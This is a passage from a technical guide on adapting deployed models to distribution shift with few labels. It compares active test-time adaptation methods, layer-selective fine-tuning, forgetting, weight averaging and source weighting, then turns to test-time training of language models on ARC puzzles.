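Users would have experienced the lower of the two SimATTA results, which comes from predictions made while the model was still learning. The final scores are also slightly inflated because the model was tested on the same images it had adapted on, including the labelled ones.

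Label-free methods can do better than this table suggests. In *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Wang and Ding (2025) tested the filtered entropy minimisation of Niu, Wu and colleagues on the same sequence of art, cartoons and sketches. It averaged 69.5% during the stream without any labels, compared with 74.4% for SimATTA in the table.

SimATTA also depends on the original model's confident predictions being correct. In Shi and colleagues' tests on PACS, only 67.6% of the predictions SimATTA stored as labels were correct.

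### EATTA: one label per batch

Three labels per batch soon add up if the stream is long. Wang and Ding's method, EATTA, uses at most one. They argue that the most uncertain image is a poor choice, because the model takes only one training step per batch, which isn't enough to learn much from a very hard example. The model also learns little from an easy image, so EATTA selects images on the border between familiar and unfamiliar data.

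To find them, it adds a little random noise ε to each image's features f(x) and measures how much the probability of the predicted class ŷ changes:

$$\text{diff}(x)=\big|\,p_{\hat y}(f(x))-p_{\hat y}(f(x)+\varepsilon)\,\big|$$

A person labels the image with the largest change, preferably one whose predicted class hasn't appeared among the latest labels. The model then trains on this label and on its own confident predictions, weighted so that the single label doesn't dominate the update.

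Wang and Ding compared rules for choosing which images to label, while keeping the rest of EATTA the same. They used a standard network, ResNet-50, and four altered or unusual versions of the ImageNet photo collection. The average error was 69.8% when choosing the image with the highest entropy, 68.8% with SimATTA's clustering, 68.0% with random choice and 66.9% with EATTA's rule.

The damage from entropy sampling came mostly from ImageNet-C, where its error was 61.6%, compared with 54.7% for random selection. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, entropy sampling did slightly better than random selection. With random selection throughout, balancing the human label against the model's own predictions reduced the average error from 70.2% to 68.0%, twice the improvement from choosing better images.

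### WISE-ATTA: deciding when to ask

*WISE-ATTA*, from September 2026, adds a rule for when to request a label. Its budget is a target rate, such as one label for every two batches. For each batch, it counts the images with a prediction entropy below 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes. It requests a label only if this count is high compared with those of the last 250 batches.

The argument for requesting labels when the model is confident is that an update from one label is likely to be noisy if the model is uncertain about most of the batch. Once the model has partly adapted, a correction is more likely to carry over to other images.

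A moving threshold keeps spending on target. After t batches and u labels, the share of batches that should qualify is

$$\tilde r=r+\frac{rt-u}{50}$$

Suppose the target is one label for every two batches, and the system has used 60 labels in 100 batches instead of 50. The formula gives 0.5 − 10/50, or 0.3, so only a batch in the top 30% of recent scores qualifies for a label. If the system falls more than one label behind its target, it requests a label regardless of the score. It can therefore use labels early, but it can't save many for a later shift. In the tests, it used more of its labels near the start of the stream.

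Once it has selected a batch, WISE-ATTA chooses the image whose prediction is drifting most. It keeps a second copy of the model whose weights are a running average of recent versions, and compares the two sets of class probabilities:

$$\text{drift}(x)=\lVert p(x)-\bar p(x)\rVert_2$$

Here p is the current model's prediction and p̄ is the averaged model's. A large difference means the model's prediction for the image is still changing, so a label may have more effect.

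The methods can be compared on ImageNet-K, a set of 50,000 sketches in 1,000 classes. These results are for a vision transformer and batches of 64 images:

| Method | Labels per batch | Total labels, approximately | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 0 | 70.6% |
| Filtered entropy minimisation | 0 | 0 | 59.4% |
| SimATTA | 3 | 2,350 | 57.2% |
| EATTA | 1 | 780 | 58.2% |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 780 | 57.2% |
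| WISE-ATTA | 0.5 | 390 | 58.0% |

(The opening table of *WISE-ATTA* gives 58.2% for SimATTA, 58.0% for EATTA and 57.2% for WISE-ATTA under the heading ImageNet-K. In the detailed results, the first two figures are averages over three datasets, and WISE-ATTA needs one label per batch to reach 57.2% on ImageNet-K.)

WISE-ATTA matches SimATTA with a third of the labels, but with 390 labels its error is only 1.4 points lower than that of the best label-free method. Labelling at the same rate helps more on ImageNet-R, where the error is 44.2%, compared with 48.8% without labels.

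Choosing when to label makes a modest difference by itself. At half a label per batch, it lowered the vision transformer's average error over three datasets to 57.6%, compared with 58.5% for evenly spaced labels. For ResNet-50, the improvement was 0.3 points.

### Conformal selection

Shi and colleagues' method, CPATTA, uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible classes. It starts with a labelled calibration sample (350 source images for PACS). A typical version scores each of these images as one minus the model's probability for the correct class, then sets a threshold so that about 80% of the scores are at or below it. For a new image, the set contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration sample, the set will include the correct class about 80% of the time.

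This guarantee doesn't hold under distribution shift, so CPATTA keeps adjusting the threshold, using the model's own predictions in place of the missing labels. In each batch, people label the three images with the least certain predictions, and the original model labels the images it is most certain about. These machine labels were about 94% correct on PACS, far more accurate than SimATTA's.

With the typical score, ranking a batch by certainty in the most likely class gives the same order as ranking it by top probability. The method would then select the same examples as least-confidence sampling, and its advantage would have to come from other parts, such as its more reliable machine labels.

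CPATTA also collects more labels when it detects a new kind of data. This can conflict with WISE-ATTA's rule, because a sudden shift usually lowers the model's confidence, and WISE-ATTA is then less likely to collect labels until the model has partly adjusted.

### How much selection adds

The table separates the benefit of having labels from the benefit of choosing them. The driving scores measure overlap, and the others are accuracies.

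| Test | No adaptation | Label-free | Random labels | Chosen labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, up to 300 labels (Gui and colleagues) | 43.4% | 62.5% | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| Four ImageNet versions, one label per batch (Wang and Ding) | 19.6% | 31.3% | 32.0% | 33.1% |
| PACS, up to 300 labels (Shi and colleagues) | not reported | not reported | 78.4% | 87.1% |
| Driving scans, 1% of points (Gong and colleagues) | 40.2% | 46.9% | 52.8% | 59.1% |

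In Gui and colleagues' experiment, labelling randomly chosen images added almost 20 points to the label-free result, and choosing them with SimATTA added fewer than two more. The random sample came from the full set of target images, while SimATTA had to choose from the stream as it arrived, so the comparison slightly favours random sampling.

The larger gains in the last two rows are harder to attribute to selection. Gong and colleagues' full method also changes how the model trains. Shi and colleagues' random version may also choose images for machine labelling at random, which would add many wrong labels. Wang and Ding's comparison, which shows a gain of 1.1 points, is the cleanest because it changes only the selection rule.

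A gain of one point can still be valuable. On the first learning curve in the section on budgets, reducing the error by one point would require going from 300 labels to about 930, which would cost around $13,600 at $21.50 a label. Selection software is much cheaper, but a poor selection rule can reduce accuracy by as much as a good one improves it.

The number of labels per class may explain why uncertainty sampling helps only in some tests. With 300 labels, PACS has about 43 for each of its seven classes. One label per batch on ImageNet-K gives fewer than one label per class, well within the range where the low-budget studies found uncertainty sampling unreliable.

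### Labels that arrive late or are wrong

Most benchmarks for these methods supply a correct label as soon as the system requests one. *WISE-ATTA* also tests what happens when labels arrive late. For the vision transformer on ImageNet-K, at half a label per batch, the error rose from 58.0% with no delay to 67.9% with a delay of 50 batches, slightly worse than the 66.8% it reached without any labels. A delay of 100 batches raised the error to 71.9%, worse than leaving the model unadapted, and 200 batches raised it to 93.0%. ResNet-50 was much less sensitive; its error rose from 64.6% to 66.2% over the same range.

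The model changed during the delay, so an update chosen to suit its earlier state could now do harm, even though the sketches' labels were still correct.

How much a labelling delay matters depends on how many inputs the model adapts to before the labels arrive. Fifty batches are 3,200 images, which a clinic handling 100 images a day would take a month to collect. A camera recording 30 frames a second would produce them in under two minutes. Li and colleagues assume that labelling an image takes three to five seconds, which is reasonable for everyday objects, but *FLARE* estimates 22 minutes for a radiology case.

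Wrong labels can also cancel out the benefit of requesting labels. Wang and Ding replaced the true labels with those of a larger vision model. With one label per batch, EATTA's error on ImageNet-C rose from 53.8% to 58.0%, worse than the 56.9% that filtered entropy minimisation achieved without labels. Using three machine labels per batch reduced the error to 54.5%. Human experts may make fewer mistakes than that model, but these methods often send them the cases on which experts are most likely to disagree.

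If labels take hours or days to arrive, it is safer to collect them, fine-tune a copy of the deployed model offline, and test the copy before it replaces the original. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* offers an alternative for systems that need to use each label as it arrives. It keeps the model's weights frozen, so a late label can't destabilise them, and it uses nearby labelled examples to revise a prediction only if their labels agree.

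## Choosing what to update and training on the new labels

After collecting the labels, the team has to decide how much of the model to update with them. A small update may leave part of the shift uncorrected, but after a large one the model can fit the adaptation set perfectly and still do badly on new cases.

Linear regression shows this trade in its simplest form. If a model has k adjustable numbers and trains on n labels, its expected squared error is roughly

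$$\text{error}\approx\sigma^2+b_k+\sigma^2\,\frac{k}{n}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, and b_k is the error that remains because k numbers can't express the full correction. The last term is the error from estimating those numbers on a small sample. With 100 labels, adjusting two numbers adds 2% of σ² to the error, and adjusting 50 adds 50%.

Neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, because fine-tuning starts from weights that already work and usually stays close to them. The number of weights can matter less than the number of ways in which the target data differ from the source data. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) gives an example where the shift adds a constant offset to the inputs. The direction of the offset can be found from unlabelled target data, so the few labels are needed only to correct the model along that direction.

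The table lists the main options for a vision transformer with 86 million weights that sorts images into two classes.

| What to update | Numbers to train | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or calibration | 1 or 2 | A wrong cut-off or misplaced confidence |
| Last layer | 1,538 | Useful features that the model combines wrongly |
| Normalisation scales and shifts | 38,400 | Features whose size or offset has changed |
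| One block | 7.1 million | A change at one stage of processing |
| LoRA, rank 8, two matrices per block | 295,000 | Modest changes throughout the network |
| All weights | 86 million | Anything the sample can support |

LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + UV. If W is 768 by 768 and the rank is 8, U has eight columns and V has eight rows. Together they contain 12,288 numbers, compared with 589,824 in W. LoRA therefore involves training far fewer numbers than training one full block would, but it changes every block a little.

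### Matching the layer to the shift

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* that the best layers to tune depend on the kind of shift. They tuned one part of a network at a time and froze the rest. For years, the usual advice had been to fine-tune the last few layers and leave the early ones unchanged.

Two of their tests, on Camelyon17 and FMoW, used a vision transformer. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from five hospitals, which differ in lighting and processing, and the adaptation set had 100 images. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use, and the researchers adapted the model to images from Africa with one labelled image per class. They ran both tests with two optimisers, SGD and AdamW, which use different rules to turn gradients into weight changes. Each run used the same optimiser for the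 original training and the adaptation, so the unadapted models differ too.

| Part tuned | Camelyon17, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, SGD | FMoW, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 96.2% | 35.5% | 41.7% |
| Embedding layer | 95.6% | 96.9% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 95.0% | 39.8% | 26.7% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 96.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 96.7% | 36.9% | 42.6% |
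| All weights | 92.3% | 96.4% | 38.9% | 29.2% |

With SGD, updating the embedding layer worked best for Camelyon17. This layer turns patches of pixels into the network's first features, so the result makes sense if the hospitals' images differ mainly in colour and lighting. For FMoW, updating the last three blocks worked best, probably because regions differ in the shape and spacing of their buildings.

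Which layer to update depends on what has changed, as a two-layer network can show. The network predicts v·φ(Bx), where B is the first layer, φ is a simple non-linear function and v is the last layer. If a new camera turns every input x into Mx, and M is invertible, replacing B with BM⁻¹ undoes the change exactly. Changing v alone may not, because B may have discarded information that the new inputs carry in a different place. If the inputs stay the same but every correct output doubles, doubling v is enough.

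The second case is concept shift. Lee and colleagues tested an extreme version by reversing the numbering of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the deployed model got every image wrong. Tuning all the weights raised accuracy to 85.9%, while tuning only the last layer, the best part to tune, raised it to 93.8%.

The AdamW results are a reason for caution. On Camelyon17, the unadapted AdamW model was more accurate than any of the adapted SGD models, so better training on source data improved accuracy more than the 100 target labels did. The advantage of tuning the embedding layer over tuning all the weights also shrank from 3.3 points to 0.5. On FMoW, tuning all the weights lowered accuracy by 12.5 points, while tuning the last three blocks raised it by 4.4. With a larger vision transformer, tuning all the weights did slightly better than tuning the last three blocks (52.9% and 52.4%, up from 50.3%).

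Trying each block and keeping the best requires many training runs. Lee and colleagues also tested a method that needs only one. It computes the size of each layer's gradient relative to the size of its weights, ‖g‖/‖θ‖, and gives layers with a higher ratio a higher learning rate. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, this method reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for ordinary full fine-tuning and 82.8% for trying each block.

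### Newer models and mixed shifts

In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on five robot-control models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They fine-tuned each region of a model separately and measured how far that region's weights moved relative to their original size. Changes in lighting and colour moved the vision region most, and reworded instructions moved the language region most. New objects required changes to both the vision region and the region that produces movements. The pattern was the same in all five models.

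But putting all the trainable parameters in the most affected region worked poorly when appearance, layout, objects and instructions all changed together. The table shows success rates for the largest model. The three LoRA versions train about the same number of parameters.

| Update | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 23.4% |
| LoRA on the most affected region only | 56.1% |
| LoRA spread evenly | 62.4% |
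| LoRA spread by estimated need | 73.4% |
| All weights | 74.6% |

To estimate how much adaptation each region needs, the researchers run ten unlabelled observations through the model. They compare each region's features with stored statistics from the source data and measure how strongly the region's weights affect the output. Regions with higher scores get higher-rank LoRA matrices, and regions with very low scores stay frozen.

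Moving a model between hospitals also combines different kinds of shift, so tuning a single block is risky unless the cause of the accuracy loss is clear. It might be clear if the scanner changed but the patients and labelling rules stayed the same.

Syed and colleagues also adapted a real robot arm, using 20 examples for each kind of shift. After training on reworded instructions, LoRA by estimated need succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, compared with 22 for full fine-tuning and 7 for evenly spread LoRA of about the same size. They then tried the adapted models on five new scenes without further training. Full fine-tuning succeeded in 2 to 11 of 30 attempts, depending on the scene, and LoRA by estimated need in 11 to 23. Every method trained for ten passes through the data, and full fine-tuning might have done better with fewer.

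A claim that a method chooses the right layers to retrain should be tested against retraining the same number of other layers. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) used a gradient-based diagnosis to choose three of an image classifier's seven layer groups, and retraining them removed a few of the model's 453 errors. A later version of the study tried all 35 combinations of three groups to check whether any three would have done as well. Layers with large gradients were good targets but not the best ones. Retraining the groups with the lowest scores added 13 to 20 errors.

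Updating too few parameters can also lose the benefit of starting from a pretrained model. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studies networks that replace slow physics simulations. With 1,000 target examples, tuning only the normalisation parameters and the last layer was no better than training a new network from random weights. Adding small trainable modules, equal to 5% of the network, gave an error of 0.0412 on one target, close to the 0.0387 from full fine-tuning.

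Normalisation tuning also depends heavily on the sample. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) compares the labelled sample's shift from the source data with that of the whole target domain. The method works well only if the sample captures the wider shift. Tuning on fifty images from one ward could produce scales and offsets that suit that ward but not the rest of the hospital.

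For medical images, LoRA is a reasonable first choice after the least demanding options. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) tests models that recognise dividing cells in tissue. With LoRA, the models came close to their full-data performance using 10% of the data. Training only a new last layer did clearly worse.

There is no reliable number of labels at which one method overtakes another. In a skin lesion classification study described in the review *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), LoRA beat full fine-tuning with less than about 80% of the available data, and training only the bias terms (constants added within each layer) was best below 20%. In another study, on outlining structures in medical images, the ranking changed between datasets in ways that the amount of data didn't explain.

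### Retraining only the last layer

If the lower layers stay frozen, a team can compute each image's features once and fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression. Fitting this layer takes little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times. The method works only if the features already contain the information needed for the new task.

In a standard test using bird photographs, 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. The network learns features for both the bird and the background, but its last layer relies too much on the background. Deep feature reweighting refits that layer on equal numbers of images of each combination of bird and background.

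Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why this works by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training set and the retraining set. Retraining generally improved accuracy on the worst-performing group only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original. A new random sample with the same imbalance did little. This supports setting quotas for important subgroups when the goal is to stop a model from relying on a misleading clue.

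If nobody has recorded the subgroups, a weighted loss can partly replace the quotas. One method that Hill and colleagues examine gives each example a weight proportional to

$$e^{-\gamma\hat p}$$

where p̂ is the old model's probability for the correct class. With γ = 4, an example with p̂ = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p̂ = 0.9. Wrong labels also look like hard examples, so this method needs clean ones.

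Training only the last layer can still overfit. With 768 features and 100 labelled examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit the sample perfectly, even if the labels are random. Penalizing changes from the old last-layer weights reduces the risk.

The last layer's inputs may also be the wrong features to use. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares linear classifiers fitted to different depths of a vision transformer. The final features worked well on data similar to the training data, but middle-layer features increasingly outperformed them as the shift grew. Fitting a classifier to a middle layer takes almost no extra compute, so it is worth trying before a larger update.

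### How fine-tuning causes forgetting

A network with three weights is enough to show how forgetting happens. It predicts

$$f(x)=v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$$

and the correct answer is always x₁ + x₂. In the source data x₂ is always zero, so the deployed model has v = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. The adaptation set contains one new input, (0, 1), whose correct answer is 1. The model predicts 0.

If training can change only the first layer (b₁ and b₂), it raises b₂ to 1, and the model is then right everywhere. If it can change all three weights, v and b₂ rise together. With small gradient steps, they stop at about 1.27 and 0.79, whose product is 1. The model now gets the new input right, but its prediction for the old input (1, 0) has risen from 1 to 1.27. The adaptation set contained no example that would have penalised this error.

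*Replay* supplies that example by mixing some old data into the new training set. If the training set includes both inputs, training finds weights that predict both correctly. Lee and colleagues prove that full fine-tuning on a small sample can fail in this way even when tuning only the first layer would reach zero error.

Forgetting matters even if the model will never be used on source data again. A sample of 100 cases leaves out many kinds of patient that the new hospital will eventually treat, and the model's predictions for those patients still depend on what it learned from the source data.

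One way to reduce the damage is to fit the last layer first and then fine-tune everything. The first step removes much of the error, so the second changes the features less. Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, tested this on models that several sites had trained together without pooling their data. Each site then adapted the shared model to its own data. On digits from different sources, the two-step method and ordinary fine-tuning both scored 91.2% on the site's own data. On the other sites' data, the two-step method scored 82.8% and ordinary fine-tuning 67.9%. On chest X-rays, the two-step method was better by only about 1.5 points on the site's own data and 1.3 points on the other sites' data.

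The two-step method still did better on other sites' data when Chen and colleagues held the training loss at fixed levels. They were testing whether its advantage came from less thorough training.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) is less favourable to fitting the last layer first. In its experiments, doing so only delayed the damage to the features, which were eventually damaged about as much as under ordinary full fine-tuning. The study instead favours lower learning rates for the inner layers throughout training. Its results come from small networks and may not hold for large ones, but both approaches are easy to test.

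### Averaging old and new weights

A project can also fine-tune the whole model and then move it part of the way back:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\hat\theta$$

Linear interpolation between the deployed and adapted weights gives the deployed model at α = 0 and the adapted model at α = 1. Trying several values of α requires no further training. With LoRA, multiplying the product of the added matrices by α gives the same result.

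Sometimes an equal average of the original and adapted models is better than either one. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 200 bird species. The average scored 91.5 on those species, compared with 91.1 for the fully adapted model. On a separate bird dataset, the average scored 82.3, while the adapted model scored 71.6.

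In other cases, averaging loses much of what the model has learned. *CFA* (2026) trained a model for a navigation task by reinforcement learning and tried averaging with nine values of α. Averaging trailed the paper's own method, which keeps the model's internal features close to the old ones, by more than 15 points. The three-weight network above shows how this can happen. At the halfway point, its prediction for the old input improves from 1.27 to 1.14, but its prediction for the new one falls from 1 to 0.45.

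A penalty on distance from the old weights has a related effect during training. *RoFt-Mol* (2025) includes the derivation. If the target loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, then along each of its main directions the penalised solution sits at

$$\frac{h}{h+\delta}\,\hat\theta+\frac{\delta}{h+\delta}\,\theta_0$$

where δ is the strength of the penalty and h is the curvature, or how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in that direction. With δ = 1, a direction with h = 9 moves 90% of the way to the fully adapted weights, and one with h = 0.1 moves only 9%. The model therefore changes most where the labels provide strong evidence. Simple averaging moves the same fraction in every direction.

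Preserving old behaviour during training sometimes works no better than averaging afterwards. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) compares the two for a video-search model. A loss term that preserved the old behaviour reached about the same balance of old and new performance as averaging, but in one run and without a separate search for α.

More flexible averaging can also overfit, so a single α is safer with 100 labels. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) studies merging two versions of a model. Giving every weight its own mixing coefficient fitted the small tuning sample best but performed slightly worse on the test data than using one coefficient per weight matrix or vector.

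### Keeping the weights fixed

Another option is to keep the weights frozen and store the labels in a memory. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* does this with ACTOR, a method for models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with written class names.

For each uncertain image, ACTOR finds the two most similar labelled images in its memory. If they have the same label and their average similarity to the new image is at least 0.85, ACTOR uses that label. Otherwise, it keeps the model's prediction and requests a label for later use. Once the labelling budget runs out, it also accepts the nearest image's label if it is among the model's five most likely classes.

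The main tests allowed labels for up to 10% of the images. ACTOR raised the average accuracy of the best label-free method from 68.1% to 72.7% across ten datasets. The gain was more than ten points on a flower dataset. On ImageNet and four variants of it, the average rose only from 65.2% to 66.4%.

The researchers also used the same labels to train CLIP's text prompts, updating them as the labels arrived. ACTOR scored about 2.5 points higher than this method across 15 datasets, so its gain doesn't come just from having labels. But they didn't compare ACTOR with offline fine-tuning on the full set of labels, which a hospital could do overnight. The labelling budget is also large by medical standards, since 10% of 30,000 images is 3,000 labels.

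ACTOR keeps the model's weights fixed, so the model itself cannot forget what it has already learned, and deleting a stored example removes its effect on future predictions. But ACTOR uses its stored examples only when the model is uncertain, so it misses confident mistakes, as uncertainty sampling does.

### Weighing target labels against source data

A project that still has the source data can train on both, with weight w on the average source loss and 1 − w on the average target loss. Gui and colleagues derive a bound for classification into two classes. With high probability, the trained model's target error exceeds the best achievable error by no more than

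$$wA+B\sqrt{\frac{w^2}{\lambda}+\frac{(1-w)^2}{1-\lambda}}$$

where λ is the share of examples that come from the source. A measures the distance between the two distributions and includes the lowest combined error that a single model could achieve on both. B is the sampling error, which falls as the total number of examples grows.

Suppose there are 900 source examples and 100 target examples, so λ = 0.9, and let A = 0.2 and B = 0.1.

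| Training data | Weight on source data, w | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 1 | 0.305 |
| Plain pooling | 0.9 | 0.280 |
| Best weighting | 0.675 | 0.260 |
| Target only | 0 | 0.316 |

With the best weighting, each target example counts 4.3 times as much as each source example. To find that weight, rewrite the expression under the square root as

$$1+\frac{(w-\lambda)^2}{\lambda(1-\lambda)}$$

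Setting the derivative of the bound with respect to w to zero then gives

$$A+\frac{B\,(w-\lambda)}{\lambda(1-\lambda)\sqrt{1+\frac{(w-\lambda)^2}{\lambda(1-\lambda)}}}=0$$

and solving for w gives

$$w^*=\lambda-\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)\,A}{\sqrt{B^2-A^2\lambda(1-\lambda)}}$$

The formula in Gui and colleagues' paper appears to be missing the factor λ(1 − λ) in the numerator. With the numbers above, the printed formula gives a weight of −1.6, which is impossible.

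If the formula gives a negative number or has no real solution, the best weight is zero and source data no longer help. This happens when A, the distance between the distributions, is larger than B/√(1 − λ), the error bound for training on the target sample alone. In the example, this occurs once there are 250 target labels, assuming the source data are fixed and B shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the total sample size.

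Gui and colleagues checked the general pattern by training models on different mixtures of 2,000 images from PACS. For each mixture, the target loss was lowest when w was slightly below λ, as the formula predicts for a modest shift.

For a large network, though, the bound can't supply the actual weight. B depends on the model's VC dimension d, the largest number of examples to which the model could fit every possible set of yes-or-no labels:

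$$B=2\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(2N)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here N is the total number of examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For a network with a VC dimension of one million and 1,000 examples, B is about 123. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is true but uninformative. It also doesn't account for the starting weights, which are the main reason that fine-tuning works with so few labels. Gui and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning behaves like training a much simpler model, but this is an assumption.

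A is also hard to measure, because the part that reflects concept shift depends on target labels. In practice, w is another setting to choose by testing, and 0, 0.5 and λ are sensible values to start with.

### A training recipe

The following procedure suits an adaptation set of about 50 to 500 labels. The held-out target set stays out of every step.

1. **Start with the smallest update.** Try calibration, then a new last layer, then LoRA or the block that best matches the shift, and then all weights. Compare each with the deployed model.
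2. **Try at least three learning rates, each ten times smaller than the last.** For most networks, Lee and colleagues used values such as 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, with higher ones for a last layer alone. For the vision transformers they tried eight, down to 0.00000001.
3. **Stop early.** In Syed and colleagues' simulations, full fine-tuning drove the training loss almost to zero within three passes through the data. From the fourth pass onward, the loss on validation examples rose. Lower learning rates don't remove the need to stop, because Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on other sites' data kept falling with further training even at reduced rates.
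4. **Use cross-validation if there are too few labels for a separate validation set.** Divide the labels into five groups, keeping each patient's images together, and test on each group in turn, as in the freezing-of-gait study. Then retrain on all the labels, using the chosen settings and the typical number of steps that worked best.
5. **Repeat the training with at least three random seeds.** Report the average instead of picking the best run.
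6. **Replay old data if they are available.** Choose the weight on source data in the same way as the other settings.

Published results can leave out the cost of choosing these settings. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the Camelyon17 model on 100 images but used another 100 labelled target images to choose the settings. At $21.50 a label, the second hundred would cost a hospital $2,150. Cross-validation avoids that expense but takes more computing. Testing four kinds of update at three learning rates, with five groups and three seeds, takes 180 short training runs.

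Small samples often can't show which of the leading options is better. Suppose two versions disagree on ten of 100 cases, and one is right on seven of those ten. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. When the scores are this close, the version that changes fewer weights is the safer choice.

Rare groups make the problem worse. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared methods for stopping models from relying on misleading clues, under realistic data shortages. They found that validation sets contained too few examples from rare groups to choose models or settings reliably. A project with this problem can fix its settings in advance from similar published work, or spend some of its budget on more cases from the rare group.

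Random seeds can also matter as much as the choice of method. In the SGD tests on FMoW, tuning the last layer averaged 36.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three seeds. The unadapted model scored 35.5%, so this result is not evidence of an improvement.

Replay protects mainly the kinds of case it includes. *An efficient forgetting-aware fine-tuning framework for pretrained universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) fine-tuned models that predict the forces between atoms, and measured forgetting by tracking the loss on the original data throughout. Even with replay, the weights changed a lot, and the fine-tuned model failed on some materials outside the training data that the original model had handled correctly. A hospital's replay data should therefore include rare diseases and unusual patients, as well as a random sample of old cases.

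If the source data are unavailable, the deployed model can label the inputs on which its predictions are most confident, as in SimATTA, but some of those labels will be wrong. LoRA, a distance penalty or weight averaging can limit how much the model changes without using any old data. Checking what the model has forgotten still requires some labelled examples of the old behaviour.

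## Language models fine-tuned on a handful of labelled examples

A language model can use labelled examples without any training. A team writes some solved cases into the prompt and adds a new one, and the model answers it by following the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning. With labelled pairs (x₁, y₁) to (x_k, y_k) and a new input x, the answer comes from

$$p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x_1,y_1,\ldots,x_k,y_k,x)$$

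and the deployed weights θ₀ stay as they are. Fine-tuning uses the same pairs to change the weights.

Putting the labelled examples in the prompt is easier to try than fine-tuning. It works with hosted models whose weights the user can't change, it can't cause forgetting, and the user can fix a wrong label by editing the prompt. But the model has to process the examples again for every new case. A hundred pathology reports of 800 words each would add 80,000 words to every prompt.

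### Training on a puzzle's own examples

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. Their main test was the ARC puzzles, which each show two to seven solved pairs of coloured grids that follow one unstated rule. The solver has to produce the exact output grid for a new input.

The method works in four steps:

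1. **Leave one out.** From solved pairs A, B and C, it builds a practice puzzle that shows A and B and asks for C, then does the same for A and for B. Swapping the order of the pairs on show gives six practice puzzles.
2. **Transform them.** Flipping, rotating or recolouring a whole puzzle leaves a consistent rule to find. The eight possible flips and rotations of a grid turn six practice puzzles into 48, and recolouring adds more, up to a cap of 250.
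3. **Train a temporary LoRA.** The small added matrices, φ, belong to this puzzle alone. The next puzzle starts again from the original weights.
4. **Vote.** The adapted model solves several transformed versions of the real puzzle, and the method reverses the transformation on each answer. It keeps the three most common answers from each transformation, then the two most common overall, because ARC allows two attempts.

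The core of the training objective is

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{j}-\log p_{\theta_0+\phi}\big(y_j\mid \text{the other solved pairs},\,x_j\big)$$

This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that the other pairs stay in the prompt. The model is therefore trained to work out a rule from examples, which is what the real puzzle requires.

A model with one billion parameters solved roughly six times as many of 80 puzzles after this training as before. (Akyürek and colleagues give the final score as 29%, but they also describe a loss of 11 puzzles as a 38% drop, so the model seems to have solved 29 puzzles, or 36%.) The model solved 11 fewer when trained on each pair separately, without the others in the prompt, 16 fewer without the transformations, and 7 fewer when all the puzzles shared one LoRA.

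A larger model, already trained on synthetic puzzles of the same kind, improved from 18.3% to 47.1% on the full public set of 400 puzzles, though some of the gain probably came from the vote. Starting from another team's model raised the score to 53.0%, and adding a system that writes programs raised it to 61.9%, about the same as the average person's 60.2%. The combined system scored only 47.5% on a hidden set. The researchers had tuned their settings on 80 of the public puzzles, which may explain a little of the difference.

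The second test is closer to what most projects face, because flips and recolouring don't work on text. It used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 language tasks such as matching brackets and putting adjectives in order. For each task, the researchers drew ten solved examples at random and tested Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, on the rest. They repeated this with five different draws.

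| How the model used the ten examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 40.9% |
| In the prompt | 50.5% |
| Fine-tuning on each pair separately | 51.5% |
| Training with the other examples in the prompt, in one fixed order | 55.7% |
| The same, with 40 random orders | 57.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning beat prompting by only one point, and even that lead is uncertain because the standard errors average 0.4 points. Most of the improvement came from keeping the examples in the prompt during training.

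### ARC two years later

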